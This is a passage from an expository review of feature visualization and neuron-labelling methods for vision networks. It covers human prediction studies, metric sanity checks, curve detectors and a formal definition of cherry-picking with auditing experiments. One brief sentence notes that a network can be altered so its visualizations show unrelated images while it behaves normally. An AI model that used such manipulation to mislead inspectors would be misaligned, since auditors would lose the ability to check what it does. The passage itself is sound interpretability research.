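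People did slightly better on the hand-picked channels, but the difference was not significant for synthetic images (p = .18) or for photographs (p = .59). A p-value of .18 means a gap at least as large as the one for synthetic images would appear in 18 percent of such experiments if hand-picking made no difference.

These results are evidence against a strong cherry-picking effect. If the well-known pictures were rare exceptions, people should have been close to guessing on random channels. In the first experiment, people averaged 82 percent correct over 45 channels, nine of them hand-picked. Even if everyone had answered perfectly on those nine, the average on the random channels would have been about 78 percent. In the second experiment, all 80 channels were random, and people averaged 72 percent.

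The experiment doesn't show that hand-picked and random channels are equally easy. Ten people answered for nine hand-picked channels, which gives only 90 answers per type of reference image, compared with 360 for the random channels. If accuracy is around 82 percent and the answers are independent, the difference between the two groups has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points either way. The real margin is probably wider, because nine channels are a small sample however many people look at them. When the researchers analysed synthetic images and photographs together, the advantage of hand-picked channels was statistically significant (p = .035). They conclude that the effect, if it exists, is small. The comparison is also confounded, because all nine hand-picked channels came from the pooling branch, while the random ones came from all four branches.

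The comparison covers only the choice of channel. Every synthetic image came from the same method and settings, and nobody picked the clearest image from many runs. We can therefore infer little from the result about cases like Bladon and Bent's replaced panel, where the channel (or region) was fixed and the image was chosen by eye.

### Covering part of a photograph

Supporters of feature visualization sometimes argue that an optimized image should contain only what causes a unit's activation, whereas photographs can't easily show whether a unit responds to dogs' eyes or dogs' faces, because the two nearly always appear together. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this argument in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly activates a GoogLeNet unit and made two copies, each with a 90-by-90-pixel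 square covered in a uniform colour. The square sat where it lowered the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to say which copy activated the unit more.

Fifty online workers took the test with each type of reference image. Accuracy was 68 percent with synthetic images and 60 percent with no images. It was 66 to 67 percent with photographs, with a mixture of photographs and synthetic images, and with photographs blurred everywhere except at the important spot. Synthetic images weren't significantly better than any of these three, so the test didn't show their supposed causal advantage.

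People scored 60 percent without references because the photographs contain clues. Always choosing the copy in which the main object stays visible gives 63 percent, and so does always choosing the copy whose square hides the plainer area, though neither rule uses information about the unit. Carelessness probably doesn't explain the low scores, because the two lead researchers also took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the online workers.

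Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that the square can't cover exactly the part of the image that drives the unit. A finer test might favour synthetic images. Still, the result fits the later study by Fel and colleagues, in which people who saw images from the 2017 recipe did not do significantly better on a similar task than people who saw no images.

### More networks and harder questions

Those two studies used only GoogLeNet, the network on which Olah and colleagues had developed their recipe. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the two-photograph test on nine networks, with 767 randomly chosen units and more than 130,000 responses. Photographs helped people more than synthetic images did for every network. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which dates from 2014.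 With synthetic images, people tended to be less accurate on networks that classify better.

The most damaging result for feature visualization came from slightly harder questions. For two versions of ResNet50, the researchers kept the reference images but drew the test photographs from the 99th percentile of activation instead of the very top. These photographs still activate the unit more strongly than 99 percent of others do. Accuracy fell almost to chance with synthetic reference images. It also dropped sharply with real reference photographs, so the problem isn't unique to optimized images. The unit's activations formed a single smooth distribution, with no sign that the two levels of difficulty involved different kinds of behaviour. The 82 percent from the first study is therefore best read as an upper limit that holds for the most extreme photographs.

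Testing people is expensive. In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced them with a program that measures how similar two images look. Let $s(q,E)$ be the average similarity between a test photograph $q$ and a set of reference images $E$. If $E^+$ and $E^-$ are the strongly and weakly activating references, and $q^+$ and $q^-$ the right and wrong answers, the program's probability of answering correctly is

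$$p = \sigma\Big(\alpha\big[\big(s(q^+,E^+)-s(q^+,E^-)\big)-\big(s(q^-,E^+)-s(q^-,E^-)\big)\big]\Big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ and $\alpha$ sets how confident the program is. Suppose the right photograph has a similarity of 0.6 to the strongly activating references and 0.3 to the others, and the wrong one has 0.35 and 0.4. The expression in square brackets is then 0.35, and with $\alpha = 6$ the probability is 89 percent. The unit's score is the average over 20 such questions.

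With real photographs as references, these scores had a correlation of 0.80 with human accuracy across units, close to the maximum of about 0.82 that the noise in the human data allows. The program only compares how images look, without any information about what a unit detects. The close match suggests that people could be solving the task in much the same way, by matching colours, textures and shapes.

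The researchers then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks, and GoogLeNet scored highest. Many of the best-known feature visualizations come from this network, so a reader who judges the method by them is judging it on an unusually favourable example, even if nobody selected the units.

They also used the score to select the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring units in GoogLeNet and a ResNet50, then tested them on 236 people. The program had predicted 99 percent accuracy for the easiest units and about 60 percent for the hardest. Human accuracy came close to both figures, with random units in between. These tests used photographs as references, so the numbers don't carry over directly to synthetic images. But they show that selecting units can change the impression a great deal when there are thousands to choose from and a good measure to rank them by. The earlier result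 on hand-picked channels came from a much milder selection, of nine channels picked because their visualizations looked interpretable.

An untrained ResNet50 scored above chance, apparently because many of its units respond to colour. Correct predictions therefore don't prove that a unit has learned a concept.

### A flaw in the two-photograph test

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) found a problem with the test itself. They repeated it for two of the nine networks but replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of the ranking, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. People should then have scored 50 percent, but they scored 60.0 percent for ResNet50 and 53.6 percent for a vision transformer, ViT-B/32.

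People could still see the weakly activating references, so they could work by elimination. If those references show corn and one of the test photographs shows corn, the other photograph is probably the answer. Some participants in the original study had described this strategy. How well it works depends on the network, which makes raw scores hard to compare. In the 2023 study, ResNet50 scored 83 percent and ViT-B/32 scored 80 percent, but ViT-B/32 comes out ahead when measured from these new baselines. The same concern applies to the comparison of VITAL, MACO and Fourier images described earlier, because it included no score for people who saw no visualizations.

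Colin and colleagues designed two tests in which participants can't reach the answer by ruling out a wrong one. Participants see a MACO image of a sparse autoencoder feature, nine photographs that strongly activate it, and heatmaps showing where it is active. In one test, they click on the spot in a new photograph where they expect the feature to be active. Clicking a spot with average activation scores 50, and clicking the most active spot scores 100. In the other test, they describe the feature in words and rate their confidence.

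The researchers chose features by a fixed rule, taking the three that mattered most to the network's prediction on each of 559 randomly drawn images. Across six vision transformers and 377 participants, the median location score ranged from 71 to 86. A transformer trained on labelled photographs scored highest, ahead of four newer general-purpose models of about the same size. People can thus interpret modern features fairly well, but participants saw all three kinds of evidence together, so the scores don't measure how much the MACO image contributed.

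People's confidence did not reliably reflect their understanding. They felt surest about the features of DINOv2, an image model trained without labels, although it ranked last for both location and agreement between people's descriptions.

### Seeing what one expects

Recognizing something in an image is neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting a unit's behaviour. Participants in the first study rated how intuitively the synthetic images explained a set of photographs, on a scale from −100 to 100. The ratings varied widely and averaged near zero, although the same people predicted activations well above chance. Borowski and colleagues say they were often surprised that participants had found the right answer. A viewer can also see a clear face or dog, feel certain, and be wrong about the unit, which is more troubling for anyone reading a published figure.

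Part of what such a viewer sees may come from the viewer. Psychologists have studied this with images that contain only noise. *Revealing the information contents of memory within the stimulus information representation framework* describes an experiment in which people are told, falsely, that half of the images hide a face or, in another version, the letter S. People answer "yes" or "no" to whether each image contains it, and the researchers relate the answers to the pixels, for instance by subtracting the average "no" image from the average "yes" image. Random answers would leave only noise, but if people say "yes" whenever a few dark specks lie where they expect the eyes, the expected face gradually emerges.

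*Anomalous visual experience is linked to perceptual uncertainty and visual imagery vividness* cites well-known 2003 work by Gosselin and Schyns as an example of recovering the shape of an expected object from people's answers to pure noise. *Stimulus Requirements for Face Perception* describes another Gosselin and Schyns experiment, in which people judged smiles on noisy pictures of faces that had no mouth. It also reports that when other researchers drew an oval head outline around the noise, simple arrangements resembling eyes, nose and mouth were enough for people to see a face. A caption such as "face unit" could have a similar effect on people looking at a feature visualization.

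Agreement between viewers doesn't rule this out. *A machine learning approach to predict perceptual decisions* reports that seven people looked at 402 noise images, and it prints one that six of them called a face. If each person had independently called 30 percent of the images faces, one or two of the 402 would be expected to get at least six votes by chance. Some noise images may also contain a face-like arrangement by accident. In either case, if only that image is printed, most readers will agree that it looks like a face.

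Feature visualizations aren't pure noise, because the network responds to the patterns in them. The experiments show that an expectation can supply a concept, but not how often this happens with optimized images. A study could test this by adapting the design of *No common factor for illusory percepts*, which uses the same noise images twice, once with people looking for faces and once with people looking for letters. Two groups could see the same optimized image under different captions and then predict the unit's response to new photographs. If both groups found their caption convincing but only one predicted well, this would show that people can recognize a concept in an image without being able to predict the unit's response.

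### Labels written by language models

A unit often gets a text label as well as a picture, and language models now write many of these labels. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which a model receives inputs that activate a feature and writes a description. The description is then scored on how well it predicts activations, and the scores of many features are combined into one number. OpenAI introduced a version in 2023 in which GPT-4 simulated the activations. Delphi, a later system from the research group EleutherAI, cut the cost by a factor of about 150.

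Testing people's predictions is an improvement on relying on a viewer's impression, but the outcome depends on how the test counts errors. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) illustrate this in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* with a unit that responds to pets. In their example of six images, the unit is active for two dogs and a cat, but not for a bear, a monkey or a flamingo.

| Label | Recall: share of activating images that fit the label | Precision: share of fitting images that activate the unit | IoU |
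|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

"Pet" and "animal" get the same recall, and "pet", "dog" and "cat" get the same precision. The right label, "pet", scores highest only on IoU, the overlap measure Bau and colleagues used for their concept detectors.

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two sanity checks. Both start with a correct label and the list of inputs it fits. The first check randomly removes half of those inputs, as if the label were too narrow. The second adds random inputs until the list is twice as long, as if the label were too broad. A sound metric should give a lower score in both cases. To pass, a metric's score had to drop by more than 0.001 for over 90 percent of units, both on real units from vision and language models and on simulated ideal ones.

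Only five of 18 metrics passed both checks: IoU, Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, and F1 and AUPRC, which both combine precision and recall. Most failures involved rare concepts. Suppose a unit is active for 10 of 10,000 photographs and a label fits those 10 plus 10 others. The label's accuracy, the share of all photographs on which label and unit agree, is still 99.9 percent, while its IoU is only 0.5. Passing both checks is only a minimum requirement, but correlation was also the best at separating right labels from wrong ones on units whose function was already known.

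Recall failed the second check because its score never fell when the label became too broad. The same problem arises when people check labels. Asking people whether a label fits a unit's strongest images measures recall, and so, in effect, does checking a caption against a feature visualization. Neither test includes inputs that fit the label but leave the unit inactive.

The two-photograph test has a related weakness. Oikarinen and colleagues classify it as close to AUC, the chance that an activating input ranks above a non-activating one. AUC failed the second check too. A participant who mistakes a dog unit for an animal unit will still choose a photograph of a dog over one of a lorry, so participants can score highly with a caption that is much too general.

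Good metrics can also give inflated results on flawed data. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) describes structural shortcuts in public evaluation data that could raise a label's score without improving the label. In the earlier result by Korznikov and colleagues, nearly random autoencoder features earned almost the same label scores as trained ones, which is another reason to compare every score with a control.

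In vision models, a label writer that sees only a feature's top images can also pick the wrong object. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, studied features of the image encoders in two models that accept both pictures and text. One feature's top images showed birds on flowering branches, and the label written from them was about a bird. The researchers also tried labeling features without example images, by giving the model a blank white picture, adding the feature's direction to the encoder's activations, and asking the model what it saw. For the same feature, the model described a dense cluster of thin branches with berries.

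The inspection covered the 300 features on which the two methods' IoU scores differed most. Given top images overlaid with heatmaps, the label writer named an animal for 125 of them where the blank-picture method described a background. Hiding everything outside the active area reduced this to about 20. Because these features were selected for their extreme score differences, the counts don't measure how common the error is overall.

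The blank-picture method did worse than labels from top images on most other measures. Ferrando and colleagues also added random directions to check that the model wasn't producing made-up labels for any direction, and the labels then scored much lower. The best labels came from combining the two methods, so that the model was given the top images while the researchers strengthened the feature inside the encoder. Even then, with heatmaps, the model named an animal instead of a background for 116 or 117 of the 300 features, almost as often as before.

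## Whether the images describe responses to ordinary inputs

A cherry-picked visualization can mislead readers about what the optimizer usually produces. Even when a visualization is typical, the unit may not respond to similar things in ordinary photographs. Reporting every output helps only with cherry-picking. If all 120 images of a unit show dog faces, the reader learns that dog faces can drive the unit to extreme activations, but nearly all of its activations on photographs are far weaker and may have other causes.

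Bladon and Bent's face image activated the face area about four times as strongly as a photograph did, but they say the model isn't treating it as a face "in any everyday sense". *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) gives a related example from a diffusion model, where how often a feature ranks among the most active rises and falls over the steps of image generation. For one feature, the strongest visualization came from a lower peak. How often a feature is active and how strongly an image can activate it are therefore separate things to measure.

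### Comparing a visualization with photographs, layer by layer

Geirhos and colleagues tested this doubt. If a visualization of the class "cat" explains how a network recognizes cats, it should activate roughly the same units throughout the network as photographs of cats do. They tested output units of GoogLeNet (Inception V1) because it is clear what an output unit should detect.

1. Draw ten of the 1,000 classes at random and make ten visualizations of each with the 2017 method.
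2. Collect photographs of the classes from ImageNet, the dataset used to train the network, and leave out any that the network misclassifies.
3. Feed two images through the network. For each of its 138 layers and sublayers, compute the Spearman correlation between the two lists of activations. This is 1 if both images rank the layer's activations in the same order, and 0 if the rankings are unrelated.
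4. Average the correlations separately for pairs of photographs from the same class ($s_{\text{same}}$), pairs of photographs from different classes ($s_{\text{diff}}$), and pairs of a visualization and a photograph from the same class ($s_{\text{vis}}$).
5. Rescale the result for each layer:

$$\text{score} = \frac{s_{\text{vis}} - s_{\text{diff}}}{s_{\text{same}} - s_{\text{diff}}}$$

A score of 1 means that the visualization resembles photographs of its class as much as they resemble each other, and a score of 0 means that it resembles them no more than a photograph of something else does. Suppose that in some layer the correlation is 0.40 between two cat photographs, 0.30 between a cat photograph and a pizza photograph, and 0.31 between a cat visualization and a cat photograph. The score is then 0.1. Comparing every pair would have taken about 1,800 years of computing, so the researchers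 used a sample.

The score was close to 0 through about the first two thirds of the network and rose in the last third. Cosine similarity and Pearson correlation showed the same pattern. Geirhos and colleagues would accept a difference in the early layers, which respond to simple patterns such as edges. But the low scores continued into layers that the 2017 article describes as responding to parts of objects, where a good visualization of a cat should produce activations that have something in common with those for a photo of a cat. Geirhos and colleagues also warn that the higher scores near the output don't prove that the network reached similar activations in the same way.

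A reviewer asked whether the visualizations failed the check simply because they look unlike the training photographs. The researchers computed new baselines from two other photograph collections, one of which contains no ImageNet classes. Same-class photographs in these collections were still much more alike than visualizations and ImageNet photographs were, except in the last few layers. But this control compares unfamiliar photographs with each other, while the check compares a visualization with a photograph, so comparing photographs with drawings or paintings of the same class would be a closer match. The researchers also leave open the possibility that visualizations are just much further from ImageNet than either collection is.

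The layout of the images may matter too. The largest layer has 802,816 values (64 channels at 12,544 positions), and the correlation compares them position by position. A visualization with the right patterns in unusual places would therefore get a low score. Photographs of one class often share a rough layout, with the subject near the middle, whereas class visualizations tend to repeat parts of the object across the image. It isn't clear how much of the gap comes from layout.

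Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization doesn't explain how networks process natural images. This conclusion is broader than their evidence, which covers ten classes, one network and one recipe, and no units inside the network. They acknowledge that other networks might give different results. Still, anyone who uses class visualizations from this recipe to show how GoogLeNet recognizes a cat would have to explain why the middle layers respond to the visualization so differently from how they respond to a natural image of a cat.

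Passing the check would prove less than failing it, because a high score means only that the network processes the picture much like a photograph, not that the caption is correct. Suppose that every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, and that a unit responds only to the grass. A realistic visualization of cows on grass would pass because it activates the same units as the photographs, but readers would wrongly call the unit a cow detector. Real photographs that strongly activate a unit also pass almost by definition, even if the caption is wrong.

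### Newer work on the same problem

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualizations to explore a network rather than to confirm claims about it, and running the check on every new method. Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly used other methods to study the same concern.

Görgün and colleagues don't cite the check in *VITAL*, but they made a related comparison. They plotted activations from the layer just before the output on a two-dimensional map, using photographs and visualizations of five dog breeds. The photographs formed five separate clusters. All the images made with Fourier coefficients fell on a single point away from any photographs, while VITAL's images landed in the middle of the correct clusters. This looks worse for the Fourier images than the check's result, in which GoogLeNet's visualizations had begun to resemble photographs by the late layers. But such maps can distort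 distances, and the recipes were not identical.

They also found that networks often misclassify their own visualizations. Four networks other than the ResNet50 described earlier assigned between 16 and 60 percent of Fourier images to the intended class, compared with 89.6 to almost 100 percent of VITAL's images. VITAL might also do well on the check, because it imitates the activations of photographs, although it ignores where in the image they occur. A good score would be weak evidence, since the method already optimizes something close to what the check measures.

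Zhou and colleagues argue that the single most extreme image is the wrong thing to look for. They ask instead how a feature would change the whole range of natural images. Let $p(x)$ be the distribution of natural images and $s(x)$ the feature's activation. Among all distributions whose average activation reaches a chosen level, they take the one closest to $p$, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It has the form

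$$q(x) \propto p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)},$$

where a higher $\beta$ corresponds to a higher average activation. Suppose that 90 percent of natural images give an activation of 0, 9 percent give 1 and 1 percent give 3. With $\beta = 1$, the three kinds make up 67, 18 and 15 percent of the samples. With $\beta = 2$, they make up 16, 12 and 72 percent. As $\beta$ grows further, only the strongest kind remains. Samples at a moderate $\beta$ therefore include weaker causes of activation that a maximized image would leave out, though the researcher still has to choose $\beta$.

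Maximization searches for the most probable image under such a distribution, but even that image can be unlike typical samples, a problem that Zhou and colleagues call typical set mismatch. For example, if a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but nearly every actual sequence has between 45 and 75 heads.

Collecting all real images above a threshold also distorts the distribution of images. In a simulation, Zhou and colleagues compared a threshold with their own method, setting both to give an average score of 7. On a scale from 0 to 1, the threshold moved the distribution 0.62 from the original, and their method moved it 0.51. The simulation used a simple two-dimensional distribution, so it illustrates the mathematics but can't be used to estimate the difference for real photographs.

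### Two functions with the same extremes

Even a perfect optimizer would not reveal most of what a unit does. Geirhos and colleagues treat the unit as a function from images to activations and suppose an ideal visualization that gives the images with the highest and lowest activations, along with both values. They then ask how well someone could use this information to predict the activation for a new image.

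Someone who ignores both images and always guesses halfway between the two values is never wrong by more than half the range. The theorem states that, in general, no method of reading the images can guarantee a smaller maximum error. For any method and any unit, there is another possible unit with the same two images and values on which the method is wrong by at least half the range for some input. This holds for neural networks in general, and even for functions that only rise or only fall.

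An "image" with a single pixel, whose value $x$ runs from 0 to 1, is enough to illustrate it. Consider these two units:

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} 0 & x \le 0.5 \\ 2x - 1 & x > 0.5 \end{cases} \qquad g(x) = \begin{cases} 1.98x & x \le 0.5 \\ 0.98 + 0.02x & x > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

Both $f$ and $g$ have a minimum of 0 at $x = 0$ and a maximum of 1 at $x = 1$, but at $x = 0.5$, $f$ is 0 and $g$ is 0.99. The unit $f$ responds only to inputs fairly close to the optimum, while $g$ responds almost fully to anything past the middle. Any prediction for $x = 0.5$ based only on the extremes is off by at least 0.495 for one of the two units.

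Both functions are simple. A single neuron with the usual threshold at zero computes $f$, and a network with one such neuron computes $g$ as $1.98x - 1.96\max(0,\, x - 0.5)$. More images don't remove the problem, because two functions can share their five or ten highest peaks and still differ near them. The problem also applies to the dataset examples with the highest activations.

The extremes are more informative if one already knows a lot about the function. They determine a constant function, and also a linear function of one input, since two points fix a line. With two inputs, they may not determine even a linear function. The functions $x_1$ and $1 - x_2$ are both 0 at $(0, 1)$ and 1 at $(1, 0)$, but at $(1, 1)$ the first is 1 and the second is 0. This ambiguity comes from limiting each pixel separately, and it disappears if one limits the overall strength of the image instead, as Erhan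 and colleagues did for first-layer units.

A known limit on how fast the function can change also helps. In the one-pixel example, if the slope can never exceed 1.2, the activation at $x = 0.5$ must lie between 0.4 and 0.6, because the function has to get from 0 to 1 without exceeding that slope. If the slope can reach 2, the activation there can be anything from 0 to 1. The adversarial patterns described earlier show that the outputs of ordinary image networks can change much faster than such a tight limit would allow.

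The theorem describes the worst case. It shows that a misleading unit can exist for every visualization, but not how often training produces one. Geirhos and colleagues accept this. They argue that their counterexamples are simple enough for a network to learn, but say that estimating how common they are would require a much better theory of what training produces. So the theorem rules out a guarantee based on the image alone, but we can't use it to determine whether a particular image from a trained network is misleading.

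According to a theorem by Geirhos and colleagues, an observer who predicts one unit well must predict some other possible unit badly. People can still predict better than chance, because their guesses may suit the units that training tends to produce, and training may rarely produce the units they would get wrong. Their accuracy falls steeply on photographs below the very top of the ranking, which suggests that the practical problem lies between the extremes, where the theorem applies.

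Geirhos and colleagues also looked for a link between the theorem and real units. If simpler functions are easier to predict from their extremes, units whose gradient changes direction less during optimization should be easier for people to interpret. For 84 GoogLeNet units, they started optimization runs from the 20 photographs that activated each unit most and measured the angle between successive gradients. Units with smaller angles at the start of the run were easier to interpret (the correlation between angle and human score was −0.36). The link weakened when they included later steps, and a second measure, the distance of the whole run from a straight line, had almost no correlation with human scores (0.02). They call the result preliminary, which seems right given that only one of the two measures showed a relation.

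Researchers have shown that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualizations show unrelated images while it behaves almost normally on photographs. This matters most for an outside auditor, who can't assume that the network came from ordinary training.

### Causes and correlates

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert argue in *Feature Visualization* that the unnatural look of optimized images has an advantage. If a unit responds to grass and most grassy photographs contain cows, most of its dataset examples will contain cows too. Optimization favors adding a cow only if the cow raises the activation, so it can separate what causes the activation from what accompanies it.

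This benefit depends on the regularizer. With weak regularization, the image avoids misleading correlations but is less relevant to how the network responds to real photographs. Strong regularization makes the image more realistic but can bring the correlations back. For example, a generator trained on photographs of cows in fields may add a cow to an image of grass because the two rarely appeared separately in its training data.

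The argument also makes the activation-similarity check harder to interpret. A picture of grass alone would be the better visualization of the grass unit, but it would probably score lower than a picture of cows on grass, because it leaves out things that the photographs contain. A visualization could therefore score low partly because it successfully removes correlates. This is harder to accept as an explanation for a score near 0 across most of the network, since the parts of a cat that raise the "cat" score should activate some of the same units in a photograph.

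In *Zoom In*, an essay on reverse-engineering networks, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) say that a visualization establishes a causal link, because the optimizer added everything in the image to make the unit fire more. This claim is a little too strong, since the regularizer and any learned prior also shape the image. A pattern that can activate a unit also needn't be what activates it in photographs. When Zimmermann and colleagues tested the supposed causal advantage with human participants, synthetic images did not significantly outperform photographs.

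However, neither work presents the images as sufficient evidence. The 2017 article states that feature visualization alone "will never give a completely satisfactory understanding". It adds that dataset examples can cover the whole range of activations, while optimization usually produces one extreme. *Zoom In* uses both optimized images and dataset examples for the same reason. The optimized image tests whether a pattern causes activation, and the dataset examples show how the unit behaves in practice and whether it also responds to something else.

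Combining evidence can change a unit's description. In 2017, the GoogLeNet unit whose images showed cats, foxes and car bodies under the diversity term seemed to respond to two types of animal face and to cars. In 2020, Olah and colleagues described it as responding to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs.

In other cases the two kinds of evidence agree. *Probing the Probes* (2025) describes optimized images for directions that represent named concepts, including boats, cats and pool tables. The images show exaggerated features of each concept and are consistent with the natural examples closest to the same direction. But the viewers compared them by eye, for six concepts, and knew which concept to look for.

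### Curve detectors

The best case for feature visualization comes from a family of ten units in an early-to-middle layer of GoogLeNet. Images optimized for these units show curves, at a different angle for each unit, even when a diversity term pushes the images to differ. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) asked whether these extreme images represent the units' ordinary behavior, since a unit might respond to curves when it fires strongly and to something different when it fires weakly.

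One study examined unit 379 across its whole range of activations. The unit is active in only 11 percent of cases, and high activations are exponentially rarer than low ones. The study sampled images at many activation levels, including negative values that the threshold would normally set to zero. The strongest activations came from curves like the one in the visualization, and weaker ones came from curves that were too flat or slightly off angle. Values near zero mostly came from straight lines, and the most negative values came from curves turned more than 45 degrees away.

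Many of the images with the highest activations showed clocks, so the unit might have been a clock detector. To rule this out, the researchers traced the activation back to the previous layer. Before the threshold, the unit's value is a weighted sum, so each term is the exact contribution of one unit in that layer. The contributions came from units that responded to the curved edges in the image.

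Cammarata then labeled more than 800 images by hand, without seeing their activations, as containing a curve similar to the visualization, an imperfect curve, a curve at an opposing angle, or no curve. This directly tests whether a picture optimized for extreme activation also describes responses to ordinary inputs, because the photographs span the activation range. The labels separated well by activation, and images with strong activations nearly always contained a curve.

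The results for weak activations are less clear. Because strong activations are rare, most of the images labelled as curves across the whole dataset would activate the unit weakly or not at all. The researchers attribute this partly to labelling errors and chose not to plot the share of all curves that the unit detects. Instead, they weighted each activation level by how much it adds to the unit's average output. If a unit reaches 100 on 1 percent of images and 2 on another 10 percent, the rare strong activations contribute 1 to the average and the common weak ones contribute 0.2. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 percent of unit 379's output.

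The other 45 percent came from images that a person had not labelled as matching curves. When the researchers visualized the contributions from the previous layer, they found faint curves in many of these images. They suggest that the unit detects curves better than people do. That may be true, but they made these pictures with feature visualization, so their evidence against the human labels depends partly on the method under examination. An independent test of the faint curves would be more convincing.

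Artificial drawings provide independent evidence that the visualizations describe how the units respond to clear curves. The researchers drew curves with known angles and radii and recorded the response to each. Some drawings activated units up to 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs, and the drawings that activated a unit most had an angle and curvature similar to its visualization. Changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference. When the researchers rotated real images, one unit's response faded as the response of the next unit in the family grew. The units also responded less to drawings of sharp angles as the shapes became less like curves.

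The drawings also showed that barely visible changes in angle or curvature could shift the activation by several standard deviations. A picture of a smooth curve doesn't reveal this weakness, so even here the visualization shows what kind of input produces a strong activation but not how reliably it does so.

The network's weights provide further support. *Zoom In* reports that the connections into these units show a method for detecting curves, and that later units for circles and spirals use their output as expected. In *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021), the researchers set the weights of an artificial version of these units by hand. It responded much like the original units to drawn curves with a range of angles and radii. This similarity would be unlikely if the researchers' account of the units were badly wrong, though the comparison covers drawn curves rather than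 all photographs.

The researchers claim to have shown that any other causes of activation are rare or weak, not that none exist. They expected the work to take a week, but it took months. Curves are also a favourable case because they are easy to draw and the units that detect them lie only a few layers from the image, which is partly why the researchers chose them. Besides the drawn curves, Gorton relied mainly on visualizations and dataset examples. For a unit that detects dog heads, the equivalent of drawing a curve is rendering a three-dimensional model of a dog's head from many angles.

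In the next layer, dataset examples suggest that one unit responds to the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle. The unit could be mistaken for another curve detector, for curves that face upwards, except that it also has some confusing responses at two other angles.

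## Reporting all outputs and checking the selection

Cammarata and colleagues spent months checking one family of curve detectors. Few published visualizations get that much scrutiny, so readers usually have to trust that the researcher selected the image fairly. To judge whether the selection was fair, they need a rule to compare it with. Hinns and colleagues turned this idea into a formal definition in January 2026.

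### A definition of cherry-picking

The definition concerns counterfactual explanations, such as the lender's statement that an applicant would have got the loan with a higher income. Let $x$ be the applicant's case, $\mathcal F$ the set of models under consideration and $\mathcal A$ the set of explanation methods. Applying every method to every model gives the admissible explanations:

$$\mathcal{E}(x) = \{A_f(x) : f \in \mathcal F,\ A \in \mathcal A\}$$

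A utility function $u(x,e)$ scores each explanation $e$ of an input $x$, for example by how few facts it changes. The scores rank the explanations, with a fixed rule for ties, and any explanation that doesn't rank first counts as cherry-picked. If a method uses random numbers, each seed counts as a separate method.

In feature visualization, $x$ is the target, $f$ is the network, and $A$ is a complete recipe, including the parameterization, regularizer, seed and stopping step. Three parameterizations and ten seeds give 30 admissible images of one unit. If the utility is the final activation, showing any image except the one with the highest activation as the unit's picture would be cherry-picking, even if that image is the most typical of the 30. Someone who prefers typical images can use a different utility, such as average similarity to the other images, but has to choose it before seeing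 the images.

The definition breaks down if the researcher names the utility afterwards. The following invented example has three runs for one unit.

| Seed | What the image looks like | Final activation | Total variation (lower is smoother) | Average similarity to the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Brown texture | 9.4 | 0.31 | 0.60 |
| 2 | Dog's face | 9.1 | 0.22 | 0.58 |
| 3 | Fur with one eye | 9.2 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

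Choosing the run with the highest activation selects the texture, choosing the smoothest image selects the dog, and choosing the most typical image selects the fur. All three rules sound reasonable in a methods section, so a researcher who wants the dog can pick it first and then report smoothness as the selection rule. The published image will still rank first under that rule.

Hinns and colleagues call this omittance. In their example, a lender can choose among five explanations for rejecting a woman's application. The one that changes the fewest facts says she would have been accepted if she were a man with a slightly higher income. To avoid mentioning gender, the lender claims to prefer the explanation closest to her current situation, measured on rescaled features. By that measure, the explanation with a slightly higher income, a permanent job and one more year of age ranks first at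 a distance of 1.025, about 2 percent less than the 1.044 for the explanation that mentions gender.

### What an auditor can detect

Hinns and colleagues then tested whether an outside auditor could catch such a lender. In their test on Adult, a standard dataset of census records, the provider secretly avoids explanations that mention sex, relationship or marital status.

In the most favourable setting, the auditor has the code, the model and all ten seeds that the provider used. If the provider claims to report the closest explanation, the auditor can expose the deception by rerunning the code, because the reported explanations are often not the closest. If the provider claims to report the one with the fewest changes, many explanations tie, and the auditor finds nothing wrong in the first ten cases. Eight of the first 100 cases reveal the deception. If 8 percent of all cases do so, an auditor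 who checks ten at random has a 43 percent chance of missing them all, and needs to check 36 for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

In a second setting, the auditor doesn't know the seeds and can only check whether the explanations look worse than honest ones would. The researchers varied the model's seed 50 times and the explanation method's seed 50 times, each with and without the ban on sensitive features. This gave 100 pairs of runs, averaged over 500 people. In 25 pairs, the dishonest run's explanations changed fewer features than the honest run's, so an auditor who looks for poor quality would suspect the wrong run a quarter of the time. This can happen because the software stops at the first explanation that works, and a ban can steer it away from pointless changes.

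An auditor who sees only the explanations can establish almost nothing, because without limits on the models, methods and utilities, any explanation would rank first under some combination of them. The exception is when the provider claims to use a very simple model and the explanations imply behaviour that such a model can't produce.

These experiments cover one dataset and one family of methods, and none involve images. In feature visualization, an auditor who has the network can at least measure the activation an image produces. But the same seed can give a different image on each run, so failing to reproduce an image proves little.

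Even a perfect reproduction shows only that the stated procedure could have produced the image. The provider may have tried fifty other procedures first. Finding one better alternative proves cherry-picking, but ruling it out requires checking every alternative, including those the provider never mentioned. Hinns and colleagues therefore favour setting rules beforehand over detecting cherry-picking afterwards. Besides declared seeds, they want providers to disclose the computing budget in iterations and regulators in fields such as banking to agree on standard utilities and methods, so that each company has fewer options to choose from.

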